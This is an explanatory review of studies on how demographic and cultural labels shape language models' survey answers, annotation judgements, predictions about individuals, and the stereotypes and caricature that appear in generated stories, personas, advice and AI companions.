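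When the prompt named no society, the ratings from three models were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. When the ratings were compared with real survey results instead, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model. The default profile therefore resembled the models' estimates for Americans more than Americans' actual survey answers. Calling it "American" can be misleading, since American users may not recognize their own views in it.

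### Labels and judgements of offensive text

Companies also use models to judge text, for example to decide whether a comment is offensive. People disagree about such judgements, and a demographic label is supposed to make the model judge as a particular group would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested this on 23 open models, using 43,402 ratings in which 971 people scored the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales.

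A group's average rating can hide disagreement among its members, so the study compares whole distributions using the earth mover's distance. This measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. Moving 10% of the ratings by two steps on the scale counts as much as moving 20% by one step.

One of the comments criticized laws about what women can do with their bodies. Four men rated it on a scale from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive). Two chose B and two chose C. The table compares their ratings with those of a Llama model told to judge as a man.

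| Rating | Men | Model | Men, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| D | 0 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| E | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The gaps add up to a distance of 0.35. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so the study divides 0.35 by 4 and subtracts the result from 1, giving a score of 0.91. A perfect match would score 1. Without the label, the same model scores about 0.76 against these men, so the label helped in this case.

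Over the whole dataset, the effect of labels depended on the model's training. Labels improved 10 of the 11 base models, which have learned only to continue text, and on average they helped with every group. Instruction-tuned models, such as those behind chatbots, have had further training to follow requests. For these models, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. The label "Black" lowered these models' match with Black annotators by 0.033 across the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness.

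Black annotators did find the comments more offensive than annotators in general, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. The label raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080, which was the right direction but about 50% too far. Overshooting by 0.028 can't account for a loss of 0.074 on its own. The models' ratings without the label matter more. If Black annotators' average is 0.35 and a model already gives 0.35 without the label, adding 0.08 makes its rating too high.

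The labels often moved ratings in the same direction whatever the group. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average annotator did (+0.003), yet the label "woman" raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.039. On politeness, labels that raised ratings happened to improve the match, because the models had rated the emails as much less polite than people did. Only 5 of 11 labels moved ratings in the direction the group actually differed. As in the wrong-country test, a better score wasn't good evidence that the model had any accurate information about the group.

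Subtracting the effect of the label "White" from that of "Black" removes whatever the two effects have in common. The table compares the result with the real difference between Black and White annotators' average ratings.

| Task | Real difference | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |

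On offensiveness, the base models reproduced the difference between the groups almost exactly, while the instruction-tuned models exaggerated it by about half. On intimacy, the instruction-tuned models were nearly right. On politeness, both kinds of model got the direction of the difference wrong. Instruction tuning is therefore a plausible cause of the exaggeration on offensiveness, as the study argues, but it does not explain every error about these groups.

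Developers wouldn't gain much by switching to base models. Without labels, instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher than base models on average, and adding a label raised base models' scores by only 0.014. Larger models also matched annotators better in general, but labels didn't help them more than they helped smaller models.

### Why differences shrink in one study and grow in another

The norms study found that models understate differences between groups, while the annotator study found that labels can exaggerate them. Eriksson and colleagues compared a model's estimates for 90 societies with one another, so any shift shared by every label would cancel out. The annotator study compared each labelled answer with the unlabelled one, so its results include any shared shift. This difference in method can't fully explain the conflicting findings, because the predicted gap between Black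 and White annotators on offensiveness was still too large after subtracting the shared shift.

The tasks also differed. In the norms study, models predicted an average, whereas in the annotator study they judged from a group's perspective, which is closer to acting a part. Acting may encourage a model to display a group's supposed traits. GPT-5's 92-point gap in individualism between its American and Japanese answers also came from role-play. But Gemma's role-play answers shifted too little, so this is at most a tendency.

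Models can also make both errors within a single task. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models facts about 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. After adjustment for income, health and other individual facts, the real differences between other countries and the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. The models were told each person's country, but the differences they predicted were mostly within half a point of zero. They failed to predict that people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are unusually satisfied with their lives. They also exaggerated the harm done by unemployment and poor health, and three of the four greatly overestimated the benefit of education.

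Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that models give too much weight to connections that people often write about. This would fit the other results fairly well. Americans write a great deal about race and offensive language, and much less about whether Peruvians approve of reading a newspaper in a restaurant. A model could have too strong an association in the first case and almost none in the second. None of the studies measured how often these subjects appear in training text, so the explanation is a guess.

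The real differences also varied in size. In the norms study, the models' estimates for a scenario typically had a standard deviation across societies of 5% to 6% of the scale's width, and the real ratings had roughly twice that. In the offensiveness study, the label "Black" shifted instruction-tuned models' ratings by 8% of the scale, but the real difference from the average was 5%. The models therefore adjusted by similar amounts in both studies, which was too little in the first and too much in the second. The studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but a model that adjusts moderately for any label would make both errors.

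The norms study found a similar contrast, with models understating differences between societies but overstating differences between scenarios within a society, where their spread was 1.3 to 1.6 times the real one. A Japanese label could therefore lead a model to treat a blunt refusal as a much worse offence than Japanese employees do, while barely distinguishing Japan from South Korea.

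## What happens to differences between members of a group

An accurate description of a group may not fit everyone in it. Suppose three employees in the same Japanese office rate, from 1 to 10, how acceptable it is to turn down a manager's dinner invitation without giving a reason. Aiko answers 1, Kenji 2 and Mari 9, for an average of 4. An assistant that has talked with each of them guesses 2, 3 and 10, which is one point too high each time and averages 5. When a developer adds the label "Japan", the assistant guesses 4 for everyone. The average is now right, but the guesses are off by 3, 2 and 5 points, so each one is less accurate than before.

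The case for labels holds only if an answer closer to the group suits the person better. That is false for all three employees here, because the label replaced information about them. The label would have done better if the assistant had known nothing about them and guessed 7 for everyone. Changing that guess to 4 would cut Aiko's error from 6 to 3 and Kenji's from 5 to 2, although it would raise Mari's from 2 to 5.

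Psychologists have long studied this trade-off in people. Someone can judge Mari by a category, such as "Japanese office worker", or by individuating information, which is facts about Mari herself, such as how she declined the last invitation. Fiske and Neuberg (1990), in *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, place ways of forming an impression on a continuum between these two, according to how much they use a person's particular attributes. A model that has both a label and a chat history could also fall anywhere on that continuum.

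### Measuring flattening

Flattening occurs when a model's output loses real differences between members of a group. Wang and colleagues compared models with 3,200 Americans and measured flattening in free-text answers by how many of the words and phrases were distinct and how much answers from the same group differed in meaning.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that actually comes next. They think this discourages a wide range of answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because if 70% of a group says yes and 30% says no, a model gets the best training score by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7, not 1. Flattening could arise later, if the software always picks the most probable answer or if further training raises that answer's probability too far. Wang and colleagues found that choosing words more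 randomly reduced flattening but didn't remove it.

A label isn't always the reason a model's answers are too alike. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a GPT model's answers for members of one social group resembled one another more than real members' answers did. But its answers for members of different groups were nearly as similar to one another, so the model was understating differences between people in general. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports a loss of variety across whole simulated populations in all eight models tested.

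### Profiles and 1,000 survey respondents

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether demographic profiles improve average agreement at the expense of individuals. They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 topics. Seven models answered the questions in three conditions:

- **No context.** The model answered from its own general perspective, with the same prompt for every respondent.
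- **Profile.** The prompt listed the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.
- **Dialogue.** The prompt contained an invented conversation in which a simulated user with that profile asked for career or investment advice.

The profiles gave a continent but not a country, so the results apply more to demographic profiles in general than to country labels. Naming the country might have helped. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that, across 30 European countries, country explained about as much of the variation in how well models matched individuals as a set of other demographic facts did. The profiles also omitted religion, which was one of the attributes that predicted some values much better than country did in *DVMap* (2026).

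The study's measure of success, value alignment accuracy, is the average correlation between a respondent's 55 answers and the model's answers for that respondent:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ_u r(m_u, h_u)

Here N is the number of respondents, h_u is the list of respondent u's answers, and m_u is the model's list.

The homogenization rate is the share of respondents for whom the model's answers are closer to the centre of their group than their own answers are:

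rate = (1/N) × (number of respondents with ‖m_u − c_g‖ < ‖h_u − c_g‖)

For a group g, such as an age group, the centre c_g is the median answer to each question. The double bars stand for distance, the square root of the summed squared differences across the questions. In the example of the three employees, the median is 2. Mari counts as homogenized because her 9 is 7 points from the median and the assistant's 4 is 2 points from it. Aiko doesn't, because her 1 is closer to the median than the assistant's 4 is.

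The table gives the accuracy in each condition and the homogenization rate averaged over the six attributes. The dialogue rate is also averaged over the two topics.

| Model | Accuracy, no context | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career dialogue | Accuracy, investment dialogue | Rate, profile | Rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
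| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 | 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 | 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 | 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised accuracy for five models by 0.03 to 0.27, with the largest gains for the two models that had the worst default answers. But GPT-5.1's homogenization rate with profiles was 80.8%, compared with about 50% for people. Zhong and colleagues calculated the human rate by replacing the model's answers with another group member's.

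They then used a permutation test to check whether the groups themselves mattered. For each model and attribute, they shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, so that a 25-year-old might count as a 70-year-old, and recalculated the rate each time. If a model ignored age, its answers would be no closer to the centre of the person's real age group than to that of a random one, so the real rate would be similar to the shuffled rates. For five of the models, including GPT-5.1, the real rate exceeded at least 95% of the shuffled rates on all six attributes.

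This is good evidence that profiles move a model's answers towards the person's own groups, but it doesn't show by how much. The paper doesn't report the shuffled average, though GPT-5.1's rate was on average 5.4 standard deviations above it. If one standard deviation was one percentage point, the real groups would account for only about 5 points of the 80.8%. The rest would come from answers close to the centre of the whole population.

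### Why the best guess is near the average

Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles replace individuals with group prototypes. However, a good forecaster who knew only a person's group would also answer with something close to the group's average. Suppose a group's answers to a question have mean μ and variance σ². If the forecaster gives the answer *a* for everyone, the expected squared error is

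σ² + (μ − a)²

The expected squared error is smallest when *a* equals μ. If the forecaster instead gives the answer of another randomly chosen member, it is 2σ², twice the minimum.

The human baseline of 50% therefore describes a poor way to predict any individual. The figure is also 50% almost by definition, because when two people are drawn at random from a group, each is equally likely to be nearer the centre. A forecaster who predicted the group's centre for every person would have a homogenization rate of essentially 100%.

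Knowing more about each person wouldn't necessarily bring the rate down to 50%. If the available facts explain 10% of the variation in an answer, the best predictions have a standard deviation √0.10 = 0.32 times that of the real answers, so they stay much closer to the centre. When GPT-5.1 was given profiles, its answers had 0.55 times the real spread within groups, which may be more variation than a profile can justify.

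The homogenization rate also doesn't show when a model gives everyone the same answers. With no context, each model's default answers were identical for all 1,000 people, yet the rate for this condition was about 50%, because those answers were not especially close to the groups' centres. The default answers had no differences between people for a profile to remove, and adding a profile made the model's answers vary more from person to person.

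Zhong and colleagues argue that improved accuracy doesn't fully explain the models' results, because Qwen2.5 7B had a rate of 69.4% even though the profiles lowered its accuracy. But a model can also get near the centre by choosing answers from the middle of each scale, which would weaken its correlation with a person's pattern of answers. Only three of the six attributes passed the permutation test for Qwen2.5 7B, which fits that explanation.

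Exaggerated differences between groups are harder to defend. A forecaster who predicted each group's true average would leave the gaps between groups unchanged. When given profiles, four of the models widened these gaps by 40% to 77%, although GPT-5.1's gaps were about right.

Minimizing squared error also makes more sense for estimating a survey result than for giving advice, because a reply halfway between Aiko's view of refusals and Mari's might suit neither of them.

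### Whether a conversation reveals the individual

Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered the homogenization rate for all seven models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short list of labels makes a model retrieve a group prototype, and that the individual details in a conversation override the prototype.

Much of the extra distance from the centre is probably noise. If it reflected individuality, the answers should have moved closer to those of the actual respondents. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate fell the most, but its accuracy also fell, from 0.584 with no context to 0.539 with the career conversations and 0.574 with the investment ones. DeepSeek-V3 had the second-largest fall in homogenization, and its accuracy also ended below its no-context level. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest homogenization rate and the lowest accuracy, while Qwen2.5 72B was the most accurate model with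 conversations and still had a rate of 71.7%.

The conversations were unlikely to reveal much, because GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the respondent's profile. In the published example, a 57-year-old clerk asks whether to take a course in Excel, bookkeeping or project administration. GPT-5 made up that question, so it is not evidence of how the real respondent answered the survey. The only useful detail added is that the clerk mentions living in Serbia, whereas the profile given to the models listed only Europe.

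The instructions were also worded differently, which could explain some of the change. The model was instructed to give an answer that reflected the user's situation when it had a profile, but to adopt the user's perspective when it had a conversation.

Zhong and colleagues also shortened the career conversations for 200 respondents. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 85% after one turn, 81% after three and 24% after all five. DeepSeek-V3's fell more gradually, to 37%, and Qwen2.5 72B's was still 73% after five turns. The longer conversations contained more words about the invented person but few additional demographic terms, so the researchers think the added personal details explain the decline. They don't report accuracy at each length, so it's unclear whether these details helped.

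Zhong and colleagues avoided the problem of invented users by running a check on 80 real conversations from PRISM, a dataset of people's chats with language models. They compared how far four models' answers were from the group centres when the models were given a profile and when they were given a conversation. GPT-5.1's average distance was 1.78 with a profile and 1.98 with a conversation. Two other models showed similar increases, while Llama 3.1 70B's increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The conversations contained real information about individuals, but the check measured only distance from the centre, so it can't show whether the answers came closer to what these 80 people think.

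In the study's small experiment on memory, GPT-5.1 received the usual profile plus a few statements based on the respondent's own survey answers, for example that the user was sceptical of government. Its homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. Zhong and colleagues describe the result as preliminary, but they see a risk that stored facts reinforce a stereotype, because people's values correlate with their demographics. However, the statements were true of the respondent, and this experiment also lacks accuracy figures, so the answers may have improved.

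### Whether models do as well as the average

The statistical case for using group averages holds only if models get those averages roughly right. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, using 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries. They built a lookup table from half the respondents. For each of the others, it returned the most common answer among people of the same country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement, or among a broader group if there were too few matches.

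The table predicted a person's exact answer 38.8% of the time. Two Claude models and two Llama models, given the same facts and asked for a single answer, were right between 17.0% and 24.9% of the time. The table also did better when the researchers gave partial credit for near misses. It had an advantage because it used real survey answers, which the models didn't have. But the models evidently weren't giving each group's typical answer, or they would have done about as well as the table.

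Chen and colleagues also propose a stereotyping index, which compares how much of the variation in answers a group explains in the model's output and among real people:

index = η²(model) − η²(people)

In the United States, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. That could reflect an extreme stereotype, but the index would also be high if a model correctly identified each group's most common answer and gave it to every member. If 55% of one group and 45% of another say yes, this would turn a gap of 10 points into one of 100. Chance also inflates the index, because the researchers simulated only about 100 respondents per question. With seven political categories, random answers would produce an η² of about 6/99, or 6%, which is similar to the typical index on the American questions but far too small to explain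 67%.

In *Population Fidelity* (2026), a prediction that used the centre of the survey for every group was more accurate than nearly all the model set-ups tested. The median set-up's error was 56% larger than that prediction's. However, the prediction scores zero on the paper's measure of fidelity because it contains no differences between groups.

### Whether models could do better than the average

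A group's average is the best guess about a member only when nothing else is known about that person. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested how much better a model predicts a person's values when it knows their other values (*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*). They turned World Values Survey answers into statements such as "I feel very secure these days" and had GPT-4o predict which side 800 people had taken on other questions.

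| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 statements of the person's values | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements of the person's values | 63.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among people with the most similar values | 73.7% |

Demographics helped GPT-4o about as much as 50 value statements did, which is a fair result for a short profile. But GPT-4o was always less accurate than giving everyone the world's most common answer. The method in the last row, which relied on the answers of many other respondents, shows that people's values contain a good deal of information about their other answers. GPT-4o failed to use most of that information. A small Llama model that Jiang and colleagues trained on such data did slightly better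 than this method, with 74.7%.

Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 people's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict their answers in 19 new studies. Its accuracy was 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.746 when it had only 14 demographic facts about each person. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers rose more, from 0.145 to 0.197.

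Guesses can correlate better with people's answers without being closer to them. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Guessing 3 and 5 is no more accurate than guessing 3 for both, but it puts the two people in the right order.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed these predictions and those from three other datasets. They subtracted each question's average human answer from both each person's answer and the model's prediction of it, then measured how well the differences matched. The models explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations from the average. In all four datasets, predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

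Their analysis is also a reason to be cautious about the accuracy measure in Zhong and colleagues' study. If most people rate family as more important than politics, a single set of typical answers will correlate with most individuals' answers across the 55 questions. Qwen2.5 7B's default answers, which were the same for every respondent, scored 0.599, not far below the best score with a profile.

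A model's predictions can become more varied without representing individuals better, so a developer who looks only at their spread could be misled. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers widened the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the part of the variation it explained that was specific to a person and a question fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

Much of the variation that the models miss reflects real differences between people. When about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in their deviations from the average was stable. About 6 percentage points of this came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers, and the other 55 were specific to particular questions. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question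 recovered 58%. Someone may be blunt about dinner invitations but deferential in meetings, and a description of their age, job and country is unlikely to reveal that.

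## Caricature in generated stories, characters and advice

A cultural label can affect every sentence of a generated story or piece of advice, including what a character eats, how she speaks and why she turns down an invitation. In a multiple-choice survey, it can change only which option the model picks.

Suppose a writer asks a model for one sentence about Mari, the employee who sees nothing wrong with refusing her manager's dinner invitation. The writer says that Mari lives in Osaka and wants to spend Friday evening mending her bicycle. The sentence could take several forms:

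- **No cultural detail:** "Mari told her manager she couldn't come on Friday and went home to mend her bicycle."
- **Cultural detail:** "Mari told her manager that Friday was a little difficult, which he understood as a no, and went home to mend her bicycle."
- **Factual error:** "Mari said no and went home to mend her bicycle on her balcony in Osaka, with its view of Mount Fuji."
- **Stereotype:** "Mari longed to mend her bicycle but went to the dinner, because a Japanese employee never refuses a superior."
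- **Caricature:** "Mari bowed deeply, torn between duty and desire, and as cherry blossom drifted past the window she thought of her ancestors and the harmony of the group."

The second version adds a common Japanese way of refusing, which suits the scene. The third is wrong because Mount Fuji can't be seen from Osaka. The fourth assumes something about Japanese employees that isn't true of Mari. The last version is a caricature, which exaggerates the traits associated with a group, whatever the topic. Each of its details could occur in Osaka, but together they replace the bicycle and everything else particular to Mari.

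Readers who know a place can often tell such faults apart. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people what was wrong with stories GPT-4 had set in their parts of India, and sorted the complaints into seven categories. A desert at the edge of Jodhpur was a factual error, because there isn't one. A line calling filter coffee a staple of every South Indian household was a cliché, since many people there prefer tea. "Kolkata fish curry" was an oversimplification, because a local writer would name the dish. The other categories were cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, language mistakes and faulty logic. Participants felt that the clichés, even when accurate, relied on what outsiders know about India.

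### Measuring caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed a way to measure caricature without human readers. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, the four things that define a simulation. One of their examples had GPT-4 write online comments about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person. The method works like this:

1. Generate three sets of 100 comments. The target set names both the persona and the topic. The topic-only set comes from "a person" commenting on computers. The persona-only set comes from a nonbinary person, with no topic given.
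2. Convert each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Train a classifier on 80% of the target and topic-only comments, then test whether it can tell the rest apart. Cheng and colleagues call this individuation. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the target comments aren't a caricature.
3. Find the words that distinguish the persona-only comments from the topic-only ones, and the reverse. Subtract the average meaning of the topic words from that of the persona words. The result is a direction that runs from "about computers" to "about being nonbinary".
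4. Measure how closely each set of comments points in that direction, and rescale the result:

exaggeration = (s_target − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s, which lies between −1 and 1, is the average cosine similarity between a set's comments and the direction. If s is 0.1 for the topic-only comments, 0.5 for the persona-only comments and 0.4 for the target, the score is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.75. The score is 0 when the target comments resemble an unlabelled person's comments about computers, and 1 when they resemble what the model writes about the persona without a topic. GPT-4's nonbinary commenters wrote mostly about their identity, while its unlabelled commenters wrote about computers.

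Of the 15 personas in the online forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative commenters had the highest caricature scores. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones, perhaps because a vague request gives the model little to write about except the persona's identity. A question about Friday's dinner should therefore be less likely to produce caricature than a request to describe working life in Japan.

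A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The female commenters GPT-4 generated scored low, but one was delighted with her new vacuum cleaner. The method also compares GPT-4's output only with other GPT-4 output, so if real nonbinary people mention their identity more often than others do when discussing health, some of what counts as exaggeration would be accurate.

### Comparisons with human writers

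A later audit, *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,512 personas generated by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with descriptions written by people. The models gave racial markers more prominence than the human writers did and used more culturally coded language. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "algorithmic othering", meaning that minority identities become highly visible but less authentic.

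Much of this language is complimentary, which makes it easy to miss. *Marked Personas* (2023) found that GPT models' descriptions of Black women and other women of colour were especially likely to contain "resilient" or "resilience". Lutz and colleagues found the same theme in Black personas from newer open models, along with persistent stereotyping of nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. Resilience is a fine trait for one character, but giving it to most characters with the same label implies that hardship is the main fact about them.

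Cheng and colleagues suggested giving personas more facets, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the distribution of simulated personality scores closer to the human one. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) that more complex descriptions made personas less distinct, both inside the models and in their behaviour. Both results could hold, because a population can have realistic personality scores overall while its members are hard to tell apart. Neither study measured caricature in stories.

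Instructions added to a label can also do more harm than the label itself. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) placed personas in simulated social networks and found that instructions describing a persona's inner character pushed the networks towards polarization more than its demographic labels did.

### Metaphors and plots

A detail that is welcome in one story can become a caricature through repetition. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a metaphor grounded in a named culture. They collected 20 metaphors for each of five concepts in each of six conditions (five countries and one with no country named), for a total of 600. The prompt told the model to avoid tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes.

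Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 described a clay pot that shatters so that the air inside rejoins the sky. The image has a real source in Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and a single reader might think it well chosen. But if thousands of people asked for an Indian metaphor about death, most would get the same one, including those who wanted to write about an Indian Muslim or Christian.

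Chang and colleagues measured variety by the average distance in meaning between metaphors, with 0 meaning identical. Across the five concepts, the average was 0.21 when no country was named and between 0.14 and 0.16 when any of the five countries was named. The United States had the lowest average, although India and China matched it to two decimal places. Some narrowing is reasonable because naming a country rules out some material, and the American result shows that narrowing isn't confined to non-Western labels. No people judged the metaphors, so the study doesn't show whether readers from these countries would find them apt.

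Labels can also leave a story's plot unchanged. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which the main character reconnects with a small community by settling a minor, non-violent conflict. A model may therefore vary its stories too little within a country and change only surface details between countries.

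### Advice from a "native speaker"

Something similar happens with advice. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about work, friends, partners and family from an English-language forum. In one condition, the model answered in English as a native speaker of one of 12 other languages. In another, the model received and answered the question in that language, and the researchers translated the answer into English.

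One question was about a boyfriend who answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship. When it wrote in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

The personas' answers generally used more friendly and positive words, but addressed the other person's feelings less and gave less help with planning what to say. The table shows which course of action the models recommended when they had to choose one.

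| Condition | Confront | Try a less direct route | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English answer | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Native-speaker persona, in English | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Answer written in the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

The persona reduced confrontation only a third as much as writing in the other language did. In this study, the label changed the tone more than the recommendation. Because it barely exaggerated the choice of action, the effect was closer to a change of style than to a caricature.

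Won and Hu did not have native speakers check either kind of answer, so they don't claim that the translated answers were better. GPT-4o scored the tone and the practical help. When Claude Sonnet 5 rescored a sample, its scores matched GPT-4o's on the direction of 12 of 13 overall differences. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but both models could apply similar standards for tactful advice. The questions also came from an English forum, and people in Seoul or Osaka might ask about different problems.

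For the employee with the dinner invitation, "answer as a native Japanese speaker" may produce a warmer version of English advice. In the survey experiments, stating a nationality in English worked better than switching languages, but a method that improves survey answers may not improve advice.

### Feelings and temperaments

Labels also affect the emotions that models give to characters. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) had four small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini) adopt the identity of a person from each of 110 countries and name the main emotion they would feel in 7,665 real-life situations. The models assigned shame more often to people from the Asia-Pacific region, and fear and joy more often to Africans. When a couple argued about a new house, Llama's Chinese character felt shame and cited Confucian values, while its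 American character worried about where the argument might lead.

The situations came from a survey in which people had described events that made them feel a particular emotion, so the models' answers could be compared with real answers from 16 countries. The models identified joy correctly at least 85% of the time in every country, but their accuracy for shame ranged from 20% for Australia and the United States to 65% for Malawi.

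These figures are hard to interpret because short descriptions of anger, guilt and shame can look alike whatever the person's nationality. Also, if accuracy here means the share of shameful events that a model recognized, a model could raise its score for a country by answering "shame" more often. The regional differences are therefore better evidence that labels change the answers than that any particular answer is wrong.

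People talk to such characters every day through AI companions, which are chatbots used as friends or partners. In 2023 Meta introduced Liv, an AI-run social media profile described as a "proud Black queer momma of two", who often mentioned her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. Meta removed its AI profiles after they attracted wide attention in 2025, when critics called Liv a caricature.

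In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-nano, Ministral 14B and Qwen 3.5 9B answer two questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness as 300 personas, which varied by race, gender, age and income. In all three models, Asian men scored between 5 and 12 points higher than otherwise identical White men on a submissiveness scale from 16 to 80, which matches an old American stereotype.

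Aggression scores, on a scale from 29 to 145, differed between models. Ministral's Black male personas scored 21 points higher than its White male personas, and its Indigenous male personas scored 33 points higher, but GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference for either group. Much of Ministral's gap came from its White personas, which averaged 76, compared with 94 and 97 in the other models. Indigenous personas scored between 103 and 108 in all three models. The audit compared personas only with one another, so it doesn't show how far these differences depart from those between real people.

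The researchers then interviewed 12 people who had used AI companions. Each participant chose a race and gender for a companion, then talked to two versions of it without knowing how they differed. One had instructions to bring up its race naturally, and the other to have no race. All but a few preferred the version without a race. Participants called the other version's remarks, such as those about growing up as an Asian woman, forced or disorienting.

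Some participants also thought that the version without a race was better at portraying the race they had chosen. They had evidently read their own expectations into it, and those expectations could be stereotypes. One participant expected Asian companions to be polite, and another complained that a Black companion wasn't defiant enough. A companion can please its user by confirming a prejudice, so user satisfaction is a poor test for caricature.

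### Who should judge

Automated judges are cheap but seem unreliable on this subject. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 728 statements that people had labeled according to whether a particular society would recognize them as stereotypes. For instance, the claim that Mexicans are lazy is a recognized stereotype in the United States but not in the Netherlands or China.

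The models labeled far too many statements as stereotypes. With English prompts, they correctly classified only 13% to 21% of the statements that the annotators had not marked as American stereotypes. GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, scored 13%. All four models did better with Dutch prompts, and Mistral reached 42% with Chinese prompts. The researchers suspect that safety training, which tends to be strongest in English, makes models more likely to flag such statements.

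Every statement in the test is a stereotype somewhere, so the result shows that models have trouble identifying where a stereotype is held, not that they would flag Mari's bicycle. A developer who used such a model to check stories for Dutch readers would get many warnings about beliefs that few Dutch people have heard of.

Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 native speakers from 71 places in India and gave each five stories set in a place they knew well. The 540 stories came from six models and were in English or one of 13 Indian languages. The readers found at least one fault in 88% of the stories, and an average of 5.4 faults per story. Stories set in towns and villages with fewer than 100,000 people typically had one more fault than those set in big cities.

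The 88% includes spelling and grammar mistakes, which were the main problem in Indian languages, so it is not a rate of caricature. There were no human-written stories for comparison, and readers looking for faults will find some in most fiction. Some prompts, such as one about a tourist who discovers a family's unfamiliar traditions, were also likely to produce clichés.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of the problem. The researchers turned the faults into 1,683 quiz questions, and the models answered 77% of the English ones correctly on average. Their scores were similar on questions based on faults in their own stories, so a model can evidently include a dish in a wedding story even when it answers correctly that the dish doesn't belong at a wedding.

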